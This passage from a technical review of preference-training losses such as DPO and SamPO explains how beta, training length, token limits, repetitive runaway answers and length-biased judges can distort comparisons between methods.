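The learning rate in Hong and colleagues' comparison is one of several settings whose effects can be mistaken for effects of the loss. The value of $\beta$ is another, and lowering it had opposite effects on length in the DPO and SamPO runs described earlier. Using the same $\beta$ for every loss does not make a comparison fair, because losses that count different numbers of tokens saturate at different points. In Chen and colleagues' sweep, neither DPO nor AdaDPO had the higher raw win rate at every setting, so testing only one could be misleading.

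How long a model is trained also affects the length of its answers. In the SamPO paper, the DPO-trained model's answers kept getting longer over three passes through UltraFeedback, while the SamPO-trained model's stayed fairly stable. Comparing two losses after the same number of steps can therefore give a different result from comparing them at their best checkpoints, or when both models have moved equally far from the reference model.

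A token limit can hide differences in answer length between methods. The MultiPref experiment in *BA-DPO* limited answers to 512 tokens. SamPO's answers averaged 421 tokens with the small model, which suggests that many reached the limit, so the true differences between methods may be larger than the table shows.

Without a tight limit on output length, a few runaway answers can dominate the average length, as may have happened with Gemma under ADPO. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, 95% of the sentences in 300 answers longer than 1,000 words were repeats of one or two sentences.

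It is also hard to measure whether the extra text was worthwhile, because the judge may favour longer answers. For the Llama models on MultiPref, the reward model used as the judge ranked the methods almost exactly by length, with scores from 4.9 for the model before preference training to 6.7 for SamPO. BA-DPO may have scored lower than DPO (6.1 against 6.5) because its shorter answers were worse, or only because the judge favoured length. A different judge could rank the methods differently, since the judges in *Judging the Judges* did not all favour length.
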